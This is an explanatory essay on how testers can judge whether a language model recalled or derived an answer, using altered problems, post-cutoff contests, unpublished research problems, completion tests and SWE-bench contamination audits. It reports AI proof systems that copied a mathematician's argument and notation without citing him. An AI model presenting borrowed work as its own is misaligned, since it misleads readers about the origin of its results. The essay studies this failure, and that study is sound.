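A model's admission that it recalled an answer is much more useful when it names a source that the reader can find, that makes the same argument, and that was published before the training cutoff. The document is then the main evidence, and the admission has helped the reader find it. A vague admission ("this is a well-known problem") may be correct even if the model gets the details wrong. Similarly, some models in Lindsey's experiments seemed to detect that something had been injected but made up what it was.

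A denial of copying deserves somewhat more weight than a denial of recall, because the model can often still read the text it would have copied from. But anyone with the log can check for copying directly. Even a sincere denial of recall is weak evidence, and a detailed account of how the model found the proof doesn't make it stronger.

Readers can test a model's answers by asking whether it has seen a problem before, using the same wording for several problems they have just invented and several famous ones whose solutions the model can recite. If it answers yes for the invented problems, its claims to have seen a problem mean little, and the same is true of its denials if it answers no for the famous ones.

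## Testing the model on altered and new problems

A model's performance on a slightly different problem is usually better evidence than its own account of where an answer came from, because a remembered answer won't carry over to the new problem the way a method would. In the worksheet problem, for example, extending the range to 1,370 would show whether the model had derived its answer or recalled it.

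The tester writes an *altered problem*, a version of a known problem changed so that the remembered answer is wrong but the difficulty is about the same. The tester works out the correct answer independently, then poses the problem in a fresh conversation with web search and code execution turned off. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) banned tools from its tests because a model could solve many of the problems with a brute-force program.

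### What each kind of change can detect

A tester could change the worksheet problem (how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5?) in at least five ways:

| Change | New question | Correct answer | Telling wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | How many of the first 1,000 positive integers share no prime factor with 10? | 400 | Any other number, if the model solves the original |
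| A number | The same question for 1 to 1,370 | 548 | 400, the stored answer |
| A condition that alters the method | Neither 2 nor 7, for 1 to 1,370 | 587 | 400, the stored answer; 548, the old method used where it fails |
| A condition that makes the problem unsolvable | Neither 2 nor 5, with no upper limit | No finite count | 400, the stored answer |
| The direction | Up to which number is the count 400? | 999 or 1,000 | None in particular |

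The third change shows why it helps to work out the likely wrong answers in advance. Divisibility by 7 doesn't depend on the last digit, so the correct method is to subtract the multiples of 2 and of 7 and add back the multiples of 14, which gives 1,370 − 685 − 195 + 97 = 587. A model that still uses the last-digit argument might discard the numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 7, which leaves four in every ten, or 548. If the range had stayed at 1,000, the same mistake would have given 400, and the tester could not have told whether the model had misused the method or recalled the original answer.

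A model's answer to an unsolvable version is harder to interpret. A model that answers 400 when the upper limit is missing may have recalled the answer from the worksheet, or it may have assumed that the user forgot to type the limit, as a helpful teacher would. If the reply mentions this assumption, it is much weaker evidence of recall.

*ReverseMath* (2026) describes an automated way to reverse a problem by hiding one of the given numbers, supplying the original answer, and asking for the hidden number. One model writes the new question, and another checks that it has a single solution. The worksheet problem would fail that check because 999 and 1,000 both give 400. Memorizing "400" as the answer to the original question doesn't help a model solve the reversed one. But earlier research found that models have particular trouble with reversed questions, so failing one is weak evidence that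 the model recalled the original answer.

Rewording a problem doesn't change its answer, so a model can still get it right from memory. Rewording is therefore useful mainly as a control. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tested three open models on grade-school problems, and the models changed their answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of them after trivial edits, such as a different character name or "5 dollars" in place of "$5". When a model is that unstable, a wrong answer after a change of numbers may have nothing to do with memory. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) therefore makes two versions of each problem, one with a single number changed and one with only the wording changed. A drop in accuracy that appears only when the number changes is better evidence of recall.

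### When the model gives the original's answer

The clearest sign of recall is that the model answers the altered problem with the original problem's answer. An arithmetic mistake could produce almost any number, so it would rarely produce that one.

An early example is a set of programming problems called *DS-1000* (2022). *DS-1000* changed what each exercise in an existing collection asked for, for instance the minimum instead of the maximum. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, still gave the solution to the original exercise in 36% of cases.

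Even this sign can mislead, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. Ten people sit around a table, and three are picked at random to give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered problem, the three speak in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. They must still sit consecutively, but with the second speaker in the middle, which is true of one in three orders, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote that the new condition simply meant the three sat consecutively, and answered 1/12.

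The model may have recalled 1/12, or it may have misread the condition and correctly derived the answer to the old problem. The researchers repeated the question 20 times, and the model was right in half of the trials. About three of the ten mistakes were of this kind. A tester who asked only once would have had an even chance of finding nothing wrong, so each altered problem is worth posing several times.

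### A worked example with 100 pairs

Testers usually alter many problems and compare the scores. Suppose a model attempts 100 original problems and an altered version of each, with these invented results:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 75 | 15 |
| **Original wrong** | 3 | 7 |

Its accuracy falls from 90% on the originals to 78% on the altered versions. To judge whether chance could explain the drop, we can ignore the 82 pairs with the same result on both versions. If the alterations made no difference, the other 18 pairs should split about evenly, with nine in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split, 15 to 3, departs from that. It squares the difference and divides by the total:

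(15 − 3)² / (15 + 3) = 144 / 18 = 8

A value of 8 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the drop is probably real. Its size is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 20 percentage points.

The test can't show whether the model recalled its answer to problem 37, one of the 15 that it solved only in the original form. The model solved three other problems only in the altered form. Recalling the original doesn't explain those three, so they give a rough idea of how often the model slips on just one version of a problem. If slips are equally common in both directions, they also account for about three of the 15. Something else explains the other 12 or so, but the totals don't show whether problem 37 is one of them.

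If a model scores 12 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, the cause may not be recall, because the altered versions may be harder. A tester can check this by giving the same pairs to a model whose training ended before the originals appeared, or to people who have seen neither version. If they also score 12 points lower on the altered problems, the drop is no evidence of recall.

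The test also can't show that the model derived its original answers to the 75 problems it solved in both forms, because a model that can derive an answer may still have recalled the one it submitted. For example, a model can recall 400 for the original worksheet and derive 548 for the new one. Anthropic found something similar when it checked Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, on software repairs. In one case the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official fix, down to its exact helper functions.

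The choice of problems can also make accuracy appear to drop when it hasn't. Some studies, including *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, alter only the problems that a model has already solved. In the invented example, that would leave 90 pairs, and accuracy would appear to fall from 100% to 83%. This selection includes originals that the model solved by luck, but excludes the three pairs in which it solved only the altered problem. That study selects its reworded problems in the same way, so comparing them with the problems whose numbers were changed is still fair.

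To test a single disputed answer, it is better to write several altered versions of the problem and run each one repeatedly. If the model solves nearly all of them, it has a working method, and it is at least plausible that the model derived the disputed answer. If it solves the original every time but fails the altered versions, recall is the better explanation, especially if it keeps giving the original answer.

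### Altered competition problems

Before 2025, accuracy often dropped sharply in such tests. GSM-Symbolic, from 2024, turned grade-school problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and found that models' performance was fragile. Huang and colleagues cite another 2024 study in which researchers changed the numbers in competition problems and accuracy fell by between 58% and 80% of the original score.

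Huang's team took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high school competitions, and had 12 doctoral students write two versions of each. In the simple version, the original method still works. The hard version changes the text about as little, but the original method fails. Both versions have new answers. The team tested 18 models, including these five:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
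|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath, a small mathematics model, shows the pattern that recall produces in such data. MATH has a training part, which developers may use to train models, and a test part. Of the 164 problems from the training part, MetaMath solved about 53 in their original form but only 12 in the simple version. Of the 115 from the test part, the number it solved rose from six to nine. Harder problems in the simple version are unlikely to explain the drop, because they should have lowered both scores. o1-mini, by contrast, lost only about one of its 154 correct answers on the training part.

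The drops on the hard versions are more difficult to interpret because those problems are harder by design. To separate the causes, the researchers read 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. With a sample of 20, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The researchers also counted as memorization the use of a familiar technique without checking that it still applies, which a model could do on a problem it had never seen. Models sometimes did worse on a hard version when the prompt included the original problem and its solution, so they also make this mistake with methods they have just read.

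### Anthropic's remade chart questions

Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), using CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Exact-text searches indicated that the training data contained most of the questions together with their answers. Anthropic then rewrote 100 questions by hand, for example by asking about the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest.

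Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination had probably not meaningfully raised its model's score.

The result is less conclusive than it looks. Memory can't make a model better at questions it has not seen, so the higher scores on the new questions must come from chance or from those questions being easier. If they are easier, that could hide a small benefit from recall on the originals. A test of 100 pairs also has a wide margin of error. Still, a large effect like the one MetaMath showed would have been hard to miss.

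Anthropic could not repeat this for MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, many of which were also in the training data. Only a few of the questions had obvious variants of equal difficulty, and those few would not have represented the whole set, so Anthropic left the benchmark out of the system card.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) lists four requirements for an altered problem: a small change to the text, the same underlying principle, roughly the same difficulty, and a single answer that differs from the original's. Logic puzzles generated by software can meet all four, but hand-written problems often can't because, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes, new numbers also change the mathematical constraints. In a problem that involves counting in runs of ten, changing 1,000 to 1,370 is harmless, but changing it to 1,373 leaves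 an incomplete run to count separately.

Altered problems also become less informative as models improve. A model that can derive almost any competition answer will solve the altered version whether or not it recalled the answer to the original. Testers who want to know what such a model can do without recall need problems whose solutions it can't have stored.

### Contests held after the training cutoff

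Contests provide new problems every year. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on March 21 and 22, after Claude Mythos Preview's training cutoff. The model scored 97.6% without tools, averaged over ten attempts at each of the six problems, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Neither model could have achieved its score by recalling the official solutions.

Three models graded those proofs, two of them Anthropic's own. Anthropic used the lowest score and reports that the outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no issues in 58 of the 60 solutions. But automated grading can be too generous. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of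 the other two, which the model graders had scored higher.

A contest's date is useful only if the model's training cutoff is reliable, and filters can fail, as they did with the 2025 AIME. Developers may also add newer material in later stages of training, including users' conversations. A new contest can also reuse an old idea, so a model may recall a method from an earlier competition even if it has never seen the question. Anyone relying on a date should leave a margin of months between the cutoff and the contest, and search for earlier versions of the problem.

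### First Proof and its unpublished solutions

For a more secure test, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in February 2026, in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already answered the questions but never shared them publicly. They posted the answers encrypted and released them about a week later. Problems with known answers are easier to grade than open ones, and each is guaranteed to have a solution.

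The first batch was an informal experiment open to anyone. In the team's own trials, public models proved only two of the ten statements. OpenAI and Google then did much better with their own systems. Undisclosed help from mathematicians may have been one reason, according to *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026). Google said its system had no such help, but nobody outside the company could verify this.

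The organizers therefore ran the second batch themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only if the provider kept no data. The organizers left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of their preliminary trials because it had no option to turn off data retention. After those trials, they dropped two problems that models had connected to published results. Each system then had 24 hours and no human help, and 30 experts reviewed the anonymous solutions.

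A third batch followed in October under similar rules, except that wrong solutions could now lose points, as First Proof (2026) announced with the results:

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organizers | Organizers |
| Best system | About 6 of 10 (Google's Aletheia) | 6 or 7 (ProofCouncil) | 9 (ProofCouncil) |
| OpenAI's model | About 5 (internal model) | 4 or 5 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
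| Solved by at least one system | Up to 8 | 7 | 10 |

ProofCouncil is academic software that calls several companies' models many times and checks their work. The June counts vary because *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by the software's developers, analyzes only nine of the problems, while First Proof's October announcement implies the higher figures. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved none of the October problems. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the June and October results because both the problems and the scoring changed. For the same reason, the rise from 7 to 9 is only rough evidence of progress.

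These results are strong evidence that current models can derive research-level proofs. They don't show that the systems derived every part themselves, and the referees found a good deal of uncredited borrowing. In June, the referees flagged missing or incorrect references in 23 of 39 submissions, and 15 of those 23 left out a relevant earlier work.

In 2025, the mathematician Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he posed a version of the problem that replaces the smoothly bending paper with flat triangles that can stretch and shrink in certain ways. His theorem doesn't apply to these, so a model would have to adapt his proof or find its own. He wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

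Three of the four systems solved the problem, and all three translated his proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places. It used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The second solution cited two older papers on the subject but not his, and the third cited him only as background to a different part of the argument. Referees passed all three because the mathematics was correct, though they said ProofCouncil's borrowing would probably get a human author's paper rejected immediately.

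The mathematics doesn't require those four letters, so the system almost certainly got them from Schwartz's paper. It may have recalled the paper, which came out in 2025, or copied from it during the run, since the systems could download papers. First Proof published the logs, so a reader could check them for a download. Either way, the system derived part of the solution itself. It took the outline from Schwartz but had to adapt it to the new maps, and its construction for the second half of the problem surprised the referees.

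The fourth system, built at Princeton, failed by citing Schwartz's theorem as if it already covered the new maps. This mistake is similar to answering 400 to the changed worksheet.

Other solutions were clearly less dependent on the literature. One system solved a problem about random heat flow using a different approach from the contributors', which impressed the referees. On a probability problem, ProofCouncil found a criterion equivalent to a case of a known conjecture but didn't recognize the connection, so it missed a published theorem that would have extended its result. A system working from memory of that literature would probably have recognized it.

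First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that referees in October scored attribution separately from correctness. They judged the citations adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. First Proof considers this a substantial improvement, but a reader still can't assume that a model has named its sources, even on problems with no published solution.

Unpublished problems stop being new once the organizers release the solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten June problems by the study's own criteria, one of them with only a partial result. The study appeared in October, but the solutions had been public since June 10. Readers would need to know when the runs took place and what the system could read before counting this as performance on unseen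 problems. Several newer tests avoid this difficulty by continually drawing new problems from recent papers, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) explains.

### FrontierMath Erdős and problems nobody has solved

Testing a model on open problems doesn't require anyone to keep a solution secret. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that they judged important enough for a leading journal to publish a person's proof or disproof. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. It has one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access, but it can consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022.

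A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five. One of these results disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

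The gap between this 3% and a score above 90% on competition problems doesn't establish recall, because the open problems are vastly harder and the models must also write their proofs in Lean, where they can fail despite having a correct idea. The score is useful because every success counts as evidence of derivation and the failures are public too. OpenAI gave a rough equivalent in October when it released 372 groups of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, or around 9%. As Liu notes, about half of the manuscripts were unverified at the time, and OpenAI chose the problems itself.

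As with the earlier Erdős problems, success is evidence that the model did not recall a finished solution, but it may still have recalled the method. Adamczewski and Bloom chose famous problems partly to reduce the chance that a slight modification of a known technique would solve them. Even so, the argument can be simple. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of problem 74, which is about infinite networks, is elementary and works by removing a few links at a time.

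The benchmark will also become less useful over time, because later models may train on newly published proofs of its problems. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore suggest dropping any problem resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest.

Another check, which works on a single disputed answer, is to run the model on the same problem several times and compare its arguments. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, and on a first reading Bloom and Adamczewski found three distinct arguments among the six. Its four proofs of problem 126 also contained three distinct arguments. A model reciting one stored proof would probably produce much the same argument each time. However, similar arguments do not show that the model recalled a proof. Both disproofs of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same, although there was no published disproof to recall. Varied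 arguments are also weaker evidence of derivation when the theorem is famous, because the training data may contain several different proofs of it.

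## Testing whether the model can reproduce the source text

A model that solves new problems can evidently derive answers, but it may still have recalled the one in dispute. If an earlier solution exists, a tester can run a *completion test*, which involves giving the model the start of that solution and checking whether it produces the rest. If it does, and the rest was hard to guess, the solution was very probably in the training data. The model could then have recalled the answer, though the test can't show that it did.

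### How to run a completion test

1. Choose the known text, such as a published proof that a literature search turned up. It should be older than the model's training cutoff and in its original wording.
2. Cut it in two, just before a part that is hard to guess.
3. Give the model only the first part, in a fresh conversation with web search turned off, and let it continue.
4. Compare the continuation with the real ending.
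5. Repeat the test on similar texts that the model can't have seen.

If the worksheet question is cut off after "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither", many models would guess "2 nor 5" without having seen the worksheet. Cutting it off after "How many whole numbers" leaves far more ways to continue, so an exact match would be much stronger evidence that the model had seen the worksheet.

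The simplest score is an exact match, but a single changed comma makes it fail. Testers therefore often add a measure of overlap, such as the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

A tester who can read the model's token probabilities doesn't need to generate anything. The tester feeds in the real text, notes the probability that the model gave each token of the ending, and multiplies them. For an ending of 50 tokens, small differences add up:

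- At 0.98 per token, the whole ending has probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.
- At 0.70 per token, it has probability 0.70⁵⁰, or about 2 in 100 million.

If the model samples each token according to its probability, seven attempts give a 95% chance of producing the first ending at least once, while the second ending needs about 170 million attempts for the same chance. But a model that always picks the most probable token would reproduce both endings exactly, because when a token has probability 0.70, no other token can exceed 0.30. It would fail to reproduce an ending if even one token were slightly less probable than an alternative. Checking for an exact match can therefore lead to a different conclusion than measuring the probability of the same passage.

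### Qwen2.5 and the missing ends of questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Other researchers had found that these models got better at mathematics even when training rewarded them at random, which rarely worked on other models. Wu's team suspected that the models had already memorized the test questions.

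The researchers gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked whether it produced the remaining 40% word for word. They also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. The last two tests in the table appeared in 2025, after Qwen2.5's release.

| Test | Questions | Completed by Llama 3.1 8B | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen's correct answers from 60% of the question | Qwen's correct answers from the full question |
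|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 3.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 83 | 0% | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

Qwen completed 273 of the 500 MATH questions but none of the 130 newer ones. Llama, a model of similar size, completed only 19 of the MATH questions, so predictable wording can't explain Qwen's result. Older questions aren't always memorized, though. Qwen completed only one of the 272 questions in MinervaMath, a set from 2022.

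The length of the missing part matters too. When the researchers withheld only the last 20% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen completed five of the 30 and Llama completed three. Neither model is likely to have seen these questions, so some of the short endings must have been easy to guess.

The correct answers are harder to interpret than the completions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size, received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question by adding that 2²⁴ should be a perfect nth power, then answered 7 with a sound argument. The condition holds exactly when n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. A model that recalls the question can easily derive the answer, so a correct answer alone isn't evidence that the solution was in its training data.

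Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had stored answers as well. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 but brought no reliable gain on new arithmetic problems that they generated. They conclude that the training helped the model retrieve what it had already stored. This is plausible, but arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and they found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the prompt format.

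Format also affects the completion test. When the researchers wrapped the partial MATH questions in Qwen's official chat format, the model's correct answers fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. Further training can also hide memorized text. Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer model not yet trained as an assistant, completed 43.6% of the MATH questions, while the version trained as an assistant completed 7.4%. Someone who can use a model only through a chat window may therefore see a small fraction of what it has memorized.

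If a model should have to look up the answers to a set of questions, a tester can withhold the tools instead of part of the text. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview answer BrowseComp, the web-search test, with no tools and no reasoning beforehand, and it got 24.0% right. In some long replies, however, the model worked out the answer from things it knew. Only 15.1% of the short replies were right, and Anthropic considers that figure the better upper limit on how many answers the model had memorized.

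### Comparing with text the model has never seen

A correct completion is weak evidence of memorization if the model would also complete text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. When asked to repeat a passage included in the prompt, a model did so correctly for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages it had never seen.

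They therefore recommend a *matched comparison*, which runs the same test on training text and on similar text from after the cutoff. They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the cutoff. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and always chose the most probable next token.

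| Length of the ending | Reproduced exactly, training text | Reproduced exactly, unseen text | Unseen rate as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorization at 10 tokens could therefore be ordinary prediction, but almost none of it is at 50 tokens. The 50-token rate for unseen text comes from a single passage, which was found to contain text from before the cutoff.

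These rates also determine how much a test result should change the estimated probability that a passage was in the training data. Suppose that probability is 50% for a Wikipedia passage before the test. An exact match on 10 tokens raises it to about 80%, and a match on 50 tokens raises it to about 95%. A failed test barely lowers it, to about 48% for 10 tokens and almost exactly 50% for 50 tokens. These probabilities don't measure whether the model recalled the passage when it gave a particular answer.

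Using token probabilities, Cooper's team detected memorization in roughly 2.6% of the 50-token endings, over three times as many as by exact match, at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. To count as memorized, an ending needed a probability of at least about 9 in a million, or an average of 0.79 per token. The 50-token ending above, with 0.70 per token, would fall below that threshold.

The probability that separates memorized from unmemorized text can vary greatly between kinds of text, so the tester has to find a threshold for each kind. Cooper's team compared books that were in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. After the researchers removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage in the newer books had a probability above 10⁻²¹, or about 0.38 per token. In that comparison, an ending at 0.70 per token would be strong evidence of memorization.

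By this standard, Llama had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book would likely appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A tester who can't see token probabilities would miss most of the remaining memorized text.

The same method works for a single disputed proof. The tester collects, say, 19 proofs on similar topics from papers that appeared after the training cutoff, cuts them at similar points, and measures the probability the model gives each ending. Following Cooper and colleagues, the tester then counts how many of the new proofs score at least as high as the suspected source, adds 1, and divides by the number of new proofs plus 1. If the suspected source scores higher than all 19, the result is 1/20. A proof the model had never seen would do this well at most 5% of the time.

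That guarantee holds only if the new proofs are comparable. A proof from 1982 may use notation and phrasing that no recent paper shares, and such a poor match can lead to false accusations. The new texts may also quote old ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the newer book that the researchers matched with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Such quotations make the test more conservative, because they raise the score that the suspected source must exceed.

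### Completing text that nobody left in the training data

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) seems to undermine completion tests altogether. Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

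The deletion removed only exact copies. When the researchers searched for the origins of a few surviving passages, they found near-duplicates of every one. One passage was the sentence in the US Declaration of Independence that begins "We hold these truths", with "(and women)" added after "all men". Deleting that version leaves many copies of the original in the data. When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the new models completed only about 1% of the target passages. Most of these were patterns that a model could simply continue, such as a list of months or prices.

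Cooper and colleagues object that a model that has seen a near-duplicate has, for practical purposes, seen the passage. They are right when it comes to judging provenance, because a model that reproduces a proof it learned from a lecture handout instead of the journal is still recalling it. The experiment is better evidence that failing to find an exact copy of an answer in the training data doesn't show that the answer is original.

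Liu and colleagues also show how easily such a search could fail. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and created up to 2,000 garbled versions of each by replacing tokens or switching letters between upper and lower case. After existing models were trained on the garbled versions, some could write out the original, even when no run of about five consecutive tokens from it appeared in those versions. The researchers designed the garbled texts to produce this effect and did not manage to produce it with natural text.

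A model may complete a predictable passage by guessing, even if the passage was in its training data. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier) examines passages that Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, could complete exactly. A significant share followed a template or mostly repeated the words of the prompt. One of these, a series of nearly identical drawing commands with numbers that went up by one each time, appeared only twice in the training data. An ordinary news passage that the model also completed appeared 783 times. The paper reports different patterns of internal activity for the two kinds of passage and concludes that the model guesses the predictable ones and recalls the others.

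Mathematics and code often follow templates. A model may be able to complete the last line of a proof by induction because such proofs tend to end the same way, even if it hasn't memorized that particular proof.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Software offers thousands of known texts to test against. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks in which a model reads a bug report from a public project and tries to fix the bug, which programmers have already fixed. Hidden tests check the model's *patch*, the set of changes it submits, and the original programmer's patch serves as the reference. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems that OpenAI had experts screen in 2024.

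OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because the hidden tests often reject correct patches and leading models have seen some of the fixes.

Engineers checked the tests by reviewing 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests require a function with a particular name that isn't in the bug report. Others check for fixes to different bugs. Such flaws give an advantage to a model that has memorized the original fix, because it can reproduce the function name that the test requires.

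To look for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each problem and try to draw out the fix. This is a looser completion test, in which the prompt can be a hint instead of the start of the text. The published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identification number. It described the bug, wrote out the corrected pattern for valid usernames, and gave the right line numbers. Nobody could derive these from a number.
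- GPT-5.2 received the number and part of the bug report, which was about a missing username. It wrote a check for a missing username or a missing password, exactly as in the original fix. A good programmer might have added the password unprompted, so this is weaker evidence.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. But the fix had deleted that comment, so it was part of the project before anyone fixed the bug. The model could have learned it from any older copy of the software.

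GPT-5 could see the original fix while it asked its questions, so the questions could have revealed parts of the fix. OpenAI used another model to check the strong cases for such leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI does not report trying the same questions on fixes written after the models' training cutoffs, the comparison Cooper's team would ask for.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make a company's rivals look better. But OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones, and anyone can compare the published replies with the original fixes.

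OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, instead. When it questioned models about that set, it also found some contamination, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced an original patch in full.

### Anthropic's automated auditor

Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had seen signs of memorization and wanted to know whether it explained the improvement.

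Anthropic examined the patches the model had submitted instead of asking it to complete known fixes. This bears more directly on whether the model recalled its answer, because the patches are what it wrote when it solved the problem. A Claude model compared each patch with the reference and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patch was memorized. It counted word-for-word matches in code as evidence if there were other reasonable ways to write the code, and it also counted distinctive comments. It was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate program looked for long comments copied from the reference.

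If any attempt by any of the models looked memorized, Anthropic flagged the problem and excluded it from every model's score. It then recalculated the scores at every possible threshold for flagging. A threshold of 1 keeps all the problems, and lowering it removes those with more suspicious patches.

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold. At 0.7, which removes between 8% and 15% of the problems in each set, its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points:

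| Set | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Full lead | Lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | At least 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | At least 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | At least 6.0 |

As the threshold rises and suspicious problems are added back, Mythos Preview's score stays roughly level while the older models' scores fall. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may therefore have memorized some of the harder problems, which the older models could not solve, but still concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement.

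### Can a lead at every threshold rule out memorization?

In *anthropic-error*, GitHub user kmdupr33 challenges this conclusion with a short simulation. It uses 500 made-up problems, each with a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9. The simulated Opus solves about 80% of them. The simulated Mythos solves the same problems, plus about half of those that Opus failed. Each of these extra solutions gets a higher memorization score, so the whole improvement comes from solutions that look more memorized.

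Applying Anthropic's filter to these assumptions gives the following average results:

| Threshold | Problems left | Simulated Mythos | Simulated Opus | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (all problems) | 500 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 360 | 89.4% | 84.9% | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 245 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 134 | 89.0% | 88.1% | 0.9 points |

The simulated Mythos leads at every threshold, and its score stays nearly level while Opus's score falls as problems return. Anthropic reported the same pattern, and in the simulation memorization produced all of it. The lead survives because the filter gives some memorized solutions low scores and lets them pass. The critic is therefore right that a lead at every threshold doesn't rule out memorization.

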